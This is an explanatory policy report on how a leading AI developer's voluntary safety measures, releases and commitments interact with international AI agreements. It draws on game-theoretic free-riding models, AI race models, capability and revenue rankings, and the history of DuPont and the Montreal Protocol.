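# How one leading AI developer's own safety practices affect international agreements on AI safety

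## The companies, the governments and the agreements between them

International agreements on AI safety are commitments on how developers build, test and release the most capable AI systems. States make most of these agreements, and companies have signed a few. A handful of firms make nearly all of these systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, whose Google DeepMind lab makes Gemini; Meta; Elon Musk's SpaceXAI; and several Chinese developers. Each firm also makes its own safety decisions. It may publish rules for itself, hold back a model, choose which customers and governments get one, or support a law that its rivals oppose. Any of these decisions can make it easier or harder for governments to reach an agreement.

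A leading (or dominant) developer is a company whose models, revenue or computing power put it far enough ahead that rivals and governments must react to its choices, even if the lead lasts only weeks. A unilateral practice is a safety measure, release decision or policy position that a company adopts without waiting for others and without being legally required to. A multilateral arrangement is any commitment shared by several states, or by companies from several states, from a summit declaration to a treaty. The home state is the country whose government has legal authority over the company, which for most leading developers is the United States.

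### What a company can sign, and what it can refuse

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, so a company cannot be a party to one. The International Court of Justice ruled on a related question in 1952, when Britain argued that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was both a treaty and a contract. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

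A treaty on AI would bind a developer indirectly, through national law. Each state that ratifies the treaty passes a law to carry it out, and that law binds the companies under the state's authority. Other governments can regulate what a foreign developer sells in their countries, but they have little control over what it does in its own laboratories.

Short of a treaty, a company can sign a commitment, a public promise that courts usually cannot enforce. Many such promises concern a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company can also make a conditional commitment, which binds it only if other named parties act too. Its executives can also testify before legislators. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license the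 most capable models.

A developer can also withhold a model. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Giving a model first, or only, to selected users or governments is called staged access. Governments that are not selected have no treaty right to be included.

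In most countries, governments can inspect AI companies' systems only if the companies agree. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the AI Security Institute, a British government body (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he did not order them to do anything. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself.

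Anthropic has admitted embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation to cover these evaluators and "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Until such a law exists, a company that admits inspectors voluntarily can also end their access.

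### The arrangements so far

In order of date, the main arrangements are these:

- The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023): 28 countries and the European Union, with the United States and China among them, recognised the risks of the most capable models and agreed to work together on them, without taking on any legal obligation.
- The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024): sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised, voluntarily, to publish frontier safety policies.
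- The international network of AI safety institutes (first meeting November 2024): government bodies from nine countries and the European Union began to share testing methods, with no power to bind one another or any company.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025): individual companies sign by choice, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds every developer that offers such a model in the EU whether it signs or not.
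- The India AI Impact Summit (February 2026): dozens of governments, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims.
- The US-China dialogue (September 2026): the two governments agreed to regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced in a fact sheet, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and not in a treaty.
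- The "Manchester Compact" (proposed November 2026): Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree it during the British presidency in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office has announced four principles for it but no legal form.

Only the EU's code is backed by a binding law. There is one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for frontier models.

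Companies are signatories to two items on the list, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so a developer's decision to sign or refuse affects these directly. Meta declined to sign the EU code. For the other items, a company has to work through governments. But a company's conduct matters more when an agreement has little legal force, because other governments judge the worth of a non-binding declaration largely by what developers do afterwards.

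They also have to deal with free-riding, which means benefiting from others' safety efforts while contributing less. Free-riding can lead to offsetting, where others do less in response to one actor's extra restraint and part of the safety gain is lost. The size of the loss depends partly on how far ahead the restrained company is.

### How long anyone stays in front

The list of leading AI developers is not very long if the test is model capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates how much harder some benchmarks are than others from the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones.

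OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and each leader held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this finding by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months.

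The seven-week figure measures how long individual models stay in front. A company whose new model overtakes its own previous one keeps the lead, so companies may stay in front for longer than seven weeks at a time.

The margins are also thin. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A government worried about automated hacking might therefore have named a different leader that week than one worried about AI-written research.

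Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. (At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was equivalent to about a month.) The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The strongest open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

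These lags put a rough limit on what one company can achieve by withholding a capability. After about four to seven months, anyone with the hardware may be able to run a comparable model. These figures are averages over many tests, so a particular dangerous skill could become available earlier or later. Treaty negotiations seldom finish within seven months, so a company that withholds a model to allow time for a treaty gains little time by doing so.

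### Who leads in December 2026

Either Anthropic or OpenAI leads on capability, depending on the test. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in mid-November to top the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, with a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered the index in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Even that order depends on Fable 5.2's setting. It leads only at its maximum setting, and one step down the top models all tie at 62, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra comes first on a different benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, rate Astra poor at software engineering and Fable 5.2 clever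 but expensive.

The same two models rank first and second on Epoch's index. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried them on actual Epoch tasks, neither met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees.

Anthropic leads on revenue, which is a clearer measure. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Anthropic had overtaken it by the third quarter of 2026, for which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* puts sales at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market flotation documents. OpenAI has published no equivalent accounts, so its figures come from press reports.

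Run rates, which project a short period's sales over a whole year, show the same pattern. Anthropic's filing puts its run rate at $81 billion, as Ehsan reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). OpenAI was pitching investors on a run rate of $50 billion in October and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*.

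Financial Express explains that Anthropic records the full value of certain sales through cloud providers and treats the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. This difference raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. For OpenAI to reach $17 billion by Anthropic's method, its partners would have to be keeping about $7 billion in a single quarter, roughly two fifths of what its customers paid.

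A more serious limit is that the comparison leaves out Google and Meta, which pay for AI out of very large advertising businesses and don't need to lead in AI sales to keep competing. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told an interviewer that the amount of text the models process matters more than revenue. He has a financial interest in that view, though he may be right about the longer term.

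Computing power is the hardest of the three to rank. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI judged that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. It estimated that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based on the electric power capacity OpenAI disclosed.

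That ranking is already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and also rents to others, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. SpaceX owns the largest single AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but that does not mean it has the most computing power overall. Google or OpenAI probably still does, but the 2025 estimates are not enough to determine which.

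### What a lead is good for

Several firms have briefly held a dominant position, but in December 2026 no firm clearly holds it on all three measures. The lead moves between companies much more easily than between countries, and the current leader is very likely a US company. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

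A company that leads in capability has technology it can withhold and information it can share. It can see new dangers in its own models before outsiders do, and heads of government want to hear about them. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he called for international guardrails. Amodei also argues that a company's good practices push rivals to match them, an idea he calls "Race to the Top", and writes that this "works better if you are the leading company". He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Both claims need outside evidence because he is describing his own firm's strategy, although the concession goes against his interest.

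A company with $17 billion in quarterly sales can turn down a customer or delay a release and survive the loss. But it also has more to lose. Sales of AI agents depend heavily on a few big customers, and many of the heaviest users have begun to switch to cheaper models, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who valued it at $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading and may dislike delays.

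A lead in computing power is slower to gain or lose, because data centres take a long time to build. A developer with plenty of computing power can pause and still hope to catch up afterwards, so it gives up less by holding back. This is also the lead that governments can check most easily from outside, since they can count chip shipments and photograph buildings. However, Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a promise from the best-equipped developer would leave most chips uncovered.

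## When one company's restraint spreads and when rivals cancel it

A leading developer can slow down only its own work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer. The outcome is better if rivals copy the restraint, and somewhere in between if they restrain themselves a bit less because another company is now doing more. Economists have studied which of these responses to expect since the early 1990s, mostly for countries deciding how much to cut pollution, and a small example illustrates much of what they found.

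### Two developers and a shared risk

Suppose two developers, a leader and a rival, each choose how much safety effort to make. Call the efforts s₁ and s₂ and their total S. Both benefit from the total, because an AI disaster would hurt both wherever it started, but each pays only for its own effort. Let the benefit to each be 10S − S²/2 and the cost of an effort s be s²/2. Each extra unit of safety is then worth a little less than the one before and costs a little more. (The units mean nothing in themselves. They keep the arithmetic easy.)

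The rival takes the leader's effort as given and raises its own until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit brings in 10 − S and costs s₂, so the rival stops at

s₂ = (10 − s₁)/2.

This is the rival's best response. The minus sign means that the rival removes half a unit of effort for every unit the leader adds. The leader's best response has the same form, so if neither commits to anything, they both settle at 3.33 units of effort and each get a payoff of 38.9.

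If the leader commits to an effort of 4 whatever the rival does, the rival drops to 3. The leader has added 0.67 and the rival has cut 0.33, which cancels half of the leader's increase. Total safety still rises, but the leader's payoff falls and the rival's rises. If an enforceable agreement holds both to 4, each gets a payoff of 40, and no other pair of efforts gives a higher combined payoff.

| Situation | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
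|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Leader alone commits to 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 37.5 | 41 |
| An agreement holds both to 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Leader commits first, for its own profit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 34 |

In the last row, a leader that can commit first and cares only about its own payoff commits to doing very little, because it knows the rival will then make up part of the difference. Whether moving first favours safety therefore depends on what the leader wants.

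Rivals cancel more of what the leader adds when there are more of them. Under the same formulas, the other developers cancel two thirds of it when there are three developers in total, and five sixths when there are six. Those fractions depend on the invented numbers, but the direction of the response is more general. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) shows that when each further pollution cut brings less benefit and costs more, as is usual, a country responds to another's extra cuts by cutting less itself, though this offsets only part of them.

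Real people free-ride in this setting too. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, put 120 economics students into groups of five, with each student playing a country and deciding how much pollution to cut over ten rounds. In half of the groups, one country chose first and the other four saw its choice. In theory, a self-interested first mover would cut about 18 units, compared with 30 if everyone chose at once. Most leaders instead began near 80, the level that was best for the whole group, and most followers took advantage of them. The students had been taught the theory beforehand, including the temptation to free-ride, which may have encouraged it. Sturm and Weimann also describe an earlier experiment, by van der Heijden and Moxnes, in which the leader did influence the followers, but not enough to make leading worthwhile.

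### Promises that depend on the other side

The leader in the example loses because its promise is unconditional. A conditional promise would give the rival a reason to cooperate. Suppose the leader says it will do 4 if the rival does 4, and otherwise go back to 3.33. The rival then gets 40 if it cooperates and 38.9 if it doesn't, so it cooperates.

The leader can also bring the rival to the cooperative level by promising to match it unit for unit. Each unit the rival adds then produces two units of safety, though the rival supplies only one. The rival's payoff becomes 20s − 2s² − s²/2, which peaks at s = 4, so the rival chooses the cooperative level out of self-interest.

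Both versions need the leader to see what the rival is doing. A rival that promises 4 and secretly does 3 gets 41 per period until somebody notices and 38.9 per period afterwards, compared with 40 if it keeps its promise. It gains 1 in each period it hides the cheating and loses 1.1 in each period after that, so it comes out ahead if it can stay hidden for slightly more than half of the periods that matter to it.

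*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies the same problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a secret programme needs to reach the most advanced level from before the pause. In the paper's model, the conditions for deterring cheats and for making the agreement worth joining meet at a response time of 6.89 months. This figure is not a measurement, but it gives a rough idea of how fast inspectors and governments might have to act.

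If every company makes its promise conditional on the others acting, none of them has to do anything, and all of them can still say they are willing. An unconditional step requires a greater sacrifice, but it means at least one company has acted.

### When the weakest developer decides

Everything so far assumed that safety efforts add up, but some don't. If the benefit is instead 10 times the *lower* of the two efforts, and the cost is unchanged, the rival has no reason to cut back when the leader does more. While the rival is behind, each extra unit of its own effort adds 10 to its benefit, so it gains by doing more until the cost of another unit reaches 10. It therefore matches the leader at any level up to 10. After costs, each gets 32 when both efforts are 4, and 50 when both are 10.

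The same arithmetic can also lead both companies to a lower level. If the rival refuses to go above 2, a leader at 4 gets only 12 but could get 18 by dropping to 2. Any common level between 0 and 10 can persist once both companies expect it, and the leader can shift that expectation.

Economists call this a weakest-link good. The opposite is a best-shot good, where only the highest effort counts. In that case, a leader that puts in 10 gets 50, while a rival that puts in nothing gets 100. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the distinction on people who chose in turn. As theory predicts, people free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

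AI risks include all of these. Misuse looks like a weakest-link problem, because somebody who wants help with a biological weapon will go to whichever capable model refuses least. Theft does too, since a thief needs only one company's copy of an advanced model. If the leader has strict safeguards, a rival can lose the excuse that its own safeguards would be pointless. But the two-developer formula overstates the leader's influence here. The weakest link is often an open-weight model from which users can strip the safeguards. If such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, the leader's safeguards can only encourage other closed developers to improve theirs, and that helps only until open-weight models reach the same capabilities.

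Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one company finds a reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it. Rivals will free-ride, but this does less harm than it sounds because a second company would gain little by repeating the work. The danger is that each company waits for another to fund the research.

The risk of losing control of a model during development is mostly additive, because each company that trains a very capable system adds its own share and one company's caution doesn't make another company's model safer. Slowing down therefore resembles the first version of the example, where rivals cancel part of what a leader does alone. This matters for diplomacy because a government could take a company's success in spreading security standards, for example, as a sign that a pause would spread too, even though the incentives are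 different.

### What happens to the later bargain

A leader might accept being exploited for a while if its example led to a treaty, but Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, gives a reason to doubt that it would. In his model, when countries decide separately, total pollution falls if one of them cuts its own. According to Sturm and Weimann's summary, when negotiations follow, the early cut weakens that country's bargaining position, and the final agreement achieves less than it would have otherwise.

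The example of the two developers shows why the leader's position weakens. Before anyone commits, the rival gets 38.9 without a deal, so it would sign one that holds both to 4 and gives it 40. After the leader has irrevocably committed to 4, the rival gets 41 without a deal, so the same agreement would leave it worse off. It might still accept an agreement in which the leader does 4.5 and the rival 3.5, which gives the leader 37.9 and the rival 41.9. Both would do better than without a deal, but the leader would have conceded twice, first by committing alone and then by agreeing to do more than the rival.

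In AI, the company that restrains itself and the government that negotiates are different parties. If an American company slows down for good, Washington has less to offer Beijing in exchange for Chinese restraint, even though nobody in Washington chose to give anything up. But a company can usually reverse its restraint. If it can speed up again next month, its home government keeps most of its bargaining position, though rivals have less reason to believe in the restraint. A company therefore seems unable to fully preserve its government's bargaining position and fully convince rivals at the same time.

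A treaty also has to last after it is signed. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so every member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. The deal at 4 each fails that test if the game is played only once, because the rival gains 1 by dropping to 3. It can hold if the game repeats and the leader would respond by going back to 3.33. In both of Barrett's models, such agreements improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource.

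That finding is less gloomy for AI than for the climate, because most of the few leading developers answer to one of two governments, but it becomes more relevant as the number of capable developers grows. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. A company's voluntary good behaviour does not force anyone else to participate or comply. Barrett suggests trade restrictions as one possible tool but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers to break the problem into separate, linked agreements.

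### Restraint as information

Hoel deliberately left out the possibility that other countries might imitate the one that moves first. They might do so, for example, because that country knows something they don't.

Suppose the leader tests its newest model and learns that the danger is greater than everyone thought, so the 10 in the benefit formula should be 13. If the rival believed this, its best response to an effort of 4 would be 4.5 instead of 3. The leader's restraint would then raise the rival's effort above its starting level, so the rival would no longer be offsetting that restraint.

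But the leader has a reason to claim this even if it isn't true. If the real figure is still 10 and the rival is fooled into an effort of 4.5, a leader making an effort of 4 gets 40.9. The most it could get honestly is 40, from the last row of the table. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) examines how a leader gets rational people to follow voluntarily when they know she might gain by misleading them. She can persuade them through a visible and demanding effort, but not through words alone. In the example, the leader's effort has to exceed about 4.3 before it stops gaining from a bluff. A leader that knew of the greater danger would still find that effort worthwhile, so the rival can tell an honest leader from a bluffing one.

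Brandt applies the idea to countries that are unsure what pollution cuts will cost. A country that learns its costs are low can show this by cutting first, and others then cut more if their costs are similar. DuPont's support for limits on ozone-destroying chemicals is the usual industrial example. Brandt warns that the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response.

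For AI companies, this suggests looking at what a company gives up for the safety measures it announces. A company loses little by saying that its new model is frighteningly capable, and the claim also advertises the model. Delaying the model means giving up sales, so a delay gives governments better evidence that the company is concerned about safety. It still isn't proof, because the company may be short of computing power or the model may not be good enough, and outsiders often can't tell the real reason.

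### The race for first place

The example also leaves out any prize for winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model built around that prize. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster is more likely the less careful that team was. More teams and more hostility between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also rise when teams know more about each other.

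Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change their development speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

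The two results probably differ because of timing. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of caution once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives it a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms continually adjust to each other, so a firm that learns a rival has sped up can respond. The second model looks more like the current industry, in which companies revise their plans every few months.

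How dangerous the firms believe AI to be decides most of what happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and restraint is. In between, either pattern can persist. The arithmetic behind this is fairly simple. Slowing down together is worth more to the firms than racing together once the yearly rate of disaster exceeds the growth in profits they would enjoy by racing, multiplied by the fraction of full speed that safety research can't keep up with. If racing raised both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research moved at half of full speed, that point would come at a disaster rate of 10% a year. (Each firm must also resist the temptation to break away on its own.)

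One company's example could matter most in the in-between region, because a firm's best choice there depends on what it expects the other to do. A public statement may also help there. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

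*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of one company slowing down alone. In its model, three identical labs compete for a commercial prize during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to outperforming human experts in every field. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates but gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier. Racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable and complete the period in 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

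If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. Rivals therefore help slightly here instead of cancelling the restraint. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this drop is only 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve. A slight slowdown by one lab achieves even less, and with the numbers Gan chose, rivals don't respond to it. They would slow down if the prize for winning were larger relative to what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it were smaller.

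The 75% is an assumption, not an estimate. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also runs the model at 25%, and racing still produces more risk than a common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The comparison between one lab and all labs is more useful than any individual percentage.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. People who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. A preregistered comparison between higher and lower levels of risk did not come out as predicted. If real companies behave the same way, a leader may make its rivals more reckless by pulling far ahead and less reckless by waiting. However, an experiment with individuals is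 weak evidence of how companies would behave.

The front-runner's choice also depends on how much more first place is worth than second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and a laggard who choose between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to prefer the moratorium. Racing gives up safety for very little if coming second in a safe world is worth almost as much as coming first, but it is far more attractive if the winner takes nearly everything. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when the players invest different amounts in safety and so carry different risks of losing control. A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals can easily conclude that it should win the race.

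### The race to the top

Amodei describes the Race to the Top as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them. Anthropic publishes safety techniques, which others can adopt. Its practices also attract staff. Amodei tells new hires who joined because of a particular policy to let the companies they turned down know that this was why. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the policy. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

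The two-developer model can show how strong this pressure has to be. Suppose the rival loses staff, sales or good publicity when it falls short of the leader, with a penalty of t for each unit of shortfall. When the leader does 4, the rival's best response becomes (6 + t)/2. With no penalty, the rival does 3, as before. With a penalty of 0.67, it stays at its original 3.33 and the offsetting disappears. The penalty has to reach 2 for the rival to match the leader completely. Amodei claims that these forces are "very strong", which in this model means that the penalty is high, but he gives no figures.

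How visible a safety practice is affects its spread as much as how strong it is. Job candidates can read a published safety policy and ask about it in an interview, but they can hardly see how much computing power a company uses to train its next model. Practices that help with recruiting should therefore spread more easily than those that slow a company down. The pressure to match a rival also depends on companies hiring from the same pool or selling to the same customers, which suggests that it reaches from San Francisco to London more easily than to Beijing or Hangzhou. It is probably weakest between American and Chinese companies, where an international agreement is needed most.

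A company in the lead sets a stronger example but also speeds up the field. Amodei adds that the "race to the top" strategy still works to some extent when the company is behind. thezvi takes this as an argument against the strategy. He says Anthropic joins the race to build superintelligence so it can run the race to the top, and draws others into both. He thinks the "top" isn't safe enough to justify this, particularly since a company can set an example from second place.

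In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. Adding a third identical lab raises the research share to 50% and the probability of catastrophe to 75%. To return to roughly the risk of the two-lab race, all three labs would have to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, and even then they would race faster in response. Amodei argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. By Gan's model, that would be true only if Anthropic changed its rivals' behaviour a great deal.

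The model can't settle the matter, however, because it assumes that the labs are identical and that their safety effort is fixed in advance, which excludes the influence Amodei describes. It also assumes that without the third lab there would be only two, when the people and money might have gone to another company that cared less about safety. The disagreement is about how much Anthropic's example changes other companies and who would have taken its place, and the race models don't account for either.

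### How to tell whether it works

Amodei's recruiting story is the best evidence he offers, but thezvi points out that candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may name a safety practice because they think it's the right thing to say. The companies they turned down may then get a false idea of how much recruits care. Anthropic could help by publishing how many recruits name each practice. Rivals would also have to say what they changed as a result, but they have little reason to.

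The strongest evidence that restraint spreads would be a rival adopting a burdensome practice soon after the leader did, with no new law, government request or shared scare to explain it. OpenAI's commitment to admit embedded evaluators came soon after Anthropic's. But a couple of months earlier, employees at both companies had publicly asked for ways to slow the field, so internal pressure could account for some of OpenAI's decision. The evidence is also weaker if a rival copies the name of a practice without its substance.

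Another good test is whether rivals keep a practice after the leader drops it. If competition for staff and customers sustains the practice, rivals should start to drop it too, because they would no longer lose staff or customers by doing so. If they keep it, they probably had their own reasons all along. From either result, governments could learn whether they can leave the practice to the market or need to write it into an agreement.

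It would count against the argument if rivals copied only easy measures, such as publishing documents, and never anything that delayed them. The employees' statement is some evidence of this. It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and its signers work at the companies that are supposed to be raising each other's standards. Amodei doesn't claim that setting an example is enough. He calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation.

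Pauses, including those of 2026, are harder to interpret than policies. In the cooperative pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits until either safety research or the follower catches up, and the follower goes at full speed while it is behind. A rival that keeps going at full speed after the leader stops could therefore be either cooperating or free-riding, and its behavior shows which only once it has drawn level.

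## What the ozone treaty and the chemical industry show

The chemical industry has operated under a binding treaty and a voluntary code, and its largest firms helped shape both. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, protects the ozone layer. Within a decade, world production of the main chemicals it covers had fallen by more than 80%. The code, called Responsible Care, has a much weaker record. In its early years, firms that adopted it cut their pollution no faster than firms that didn't.

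### DuPont's promise

The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap and non-toxic compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont made more of them than anyone else. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it had over half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) puts its share of the world market in 1985 at 27%.

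In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone, but DuPont itself would decide which evidence was good enough. It also lobbied to delay regulation for two or three years and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

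Johnson Wax, one of its customers, didn't wait and announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other consumer brands followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same, but few others followed, and the larger European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosol use.

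DuPont concluded that any further limits should be international. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped set up an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. Scientists then lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

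### Two changes of position

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far bigger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. The next summer two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September 1986 the company publicly supported a worldwide limit.

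Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont thereby "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front. In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont acted less alone, first winning over the CFC users in the Alliance and then waiting for the Alliance's announcement before making its own position public. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that left room for growth.

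Governments went further and agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve production by 1998. DuPont supported the treaty, provided US officials could assure it that European competitors would gain no advantage.

DuPont did not stop making CFCs, however. In February 1988 US senators wrote to ask it to stop. According to Smith's summary, DuPont held that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts and that severe ones would be irresponsible. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely by the turn of the century. It had taken about thirteen years to act on its promise, and it was still making some CFCs in 1995, which it said was at the US government's request.

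Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed a CFC phase-out in December 1988 and the following April set a target date of 1995. This is weak evidence that DuPont's example alone led rivals to give up CFCs, because a German parliamentary commission had just called for a 95% cut and CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover.

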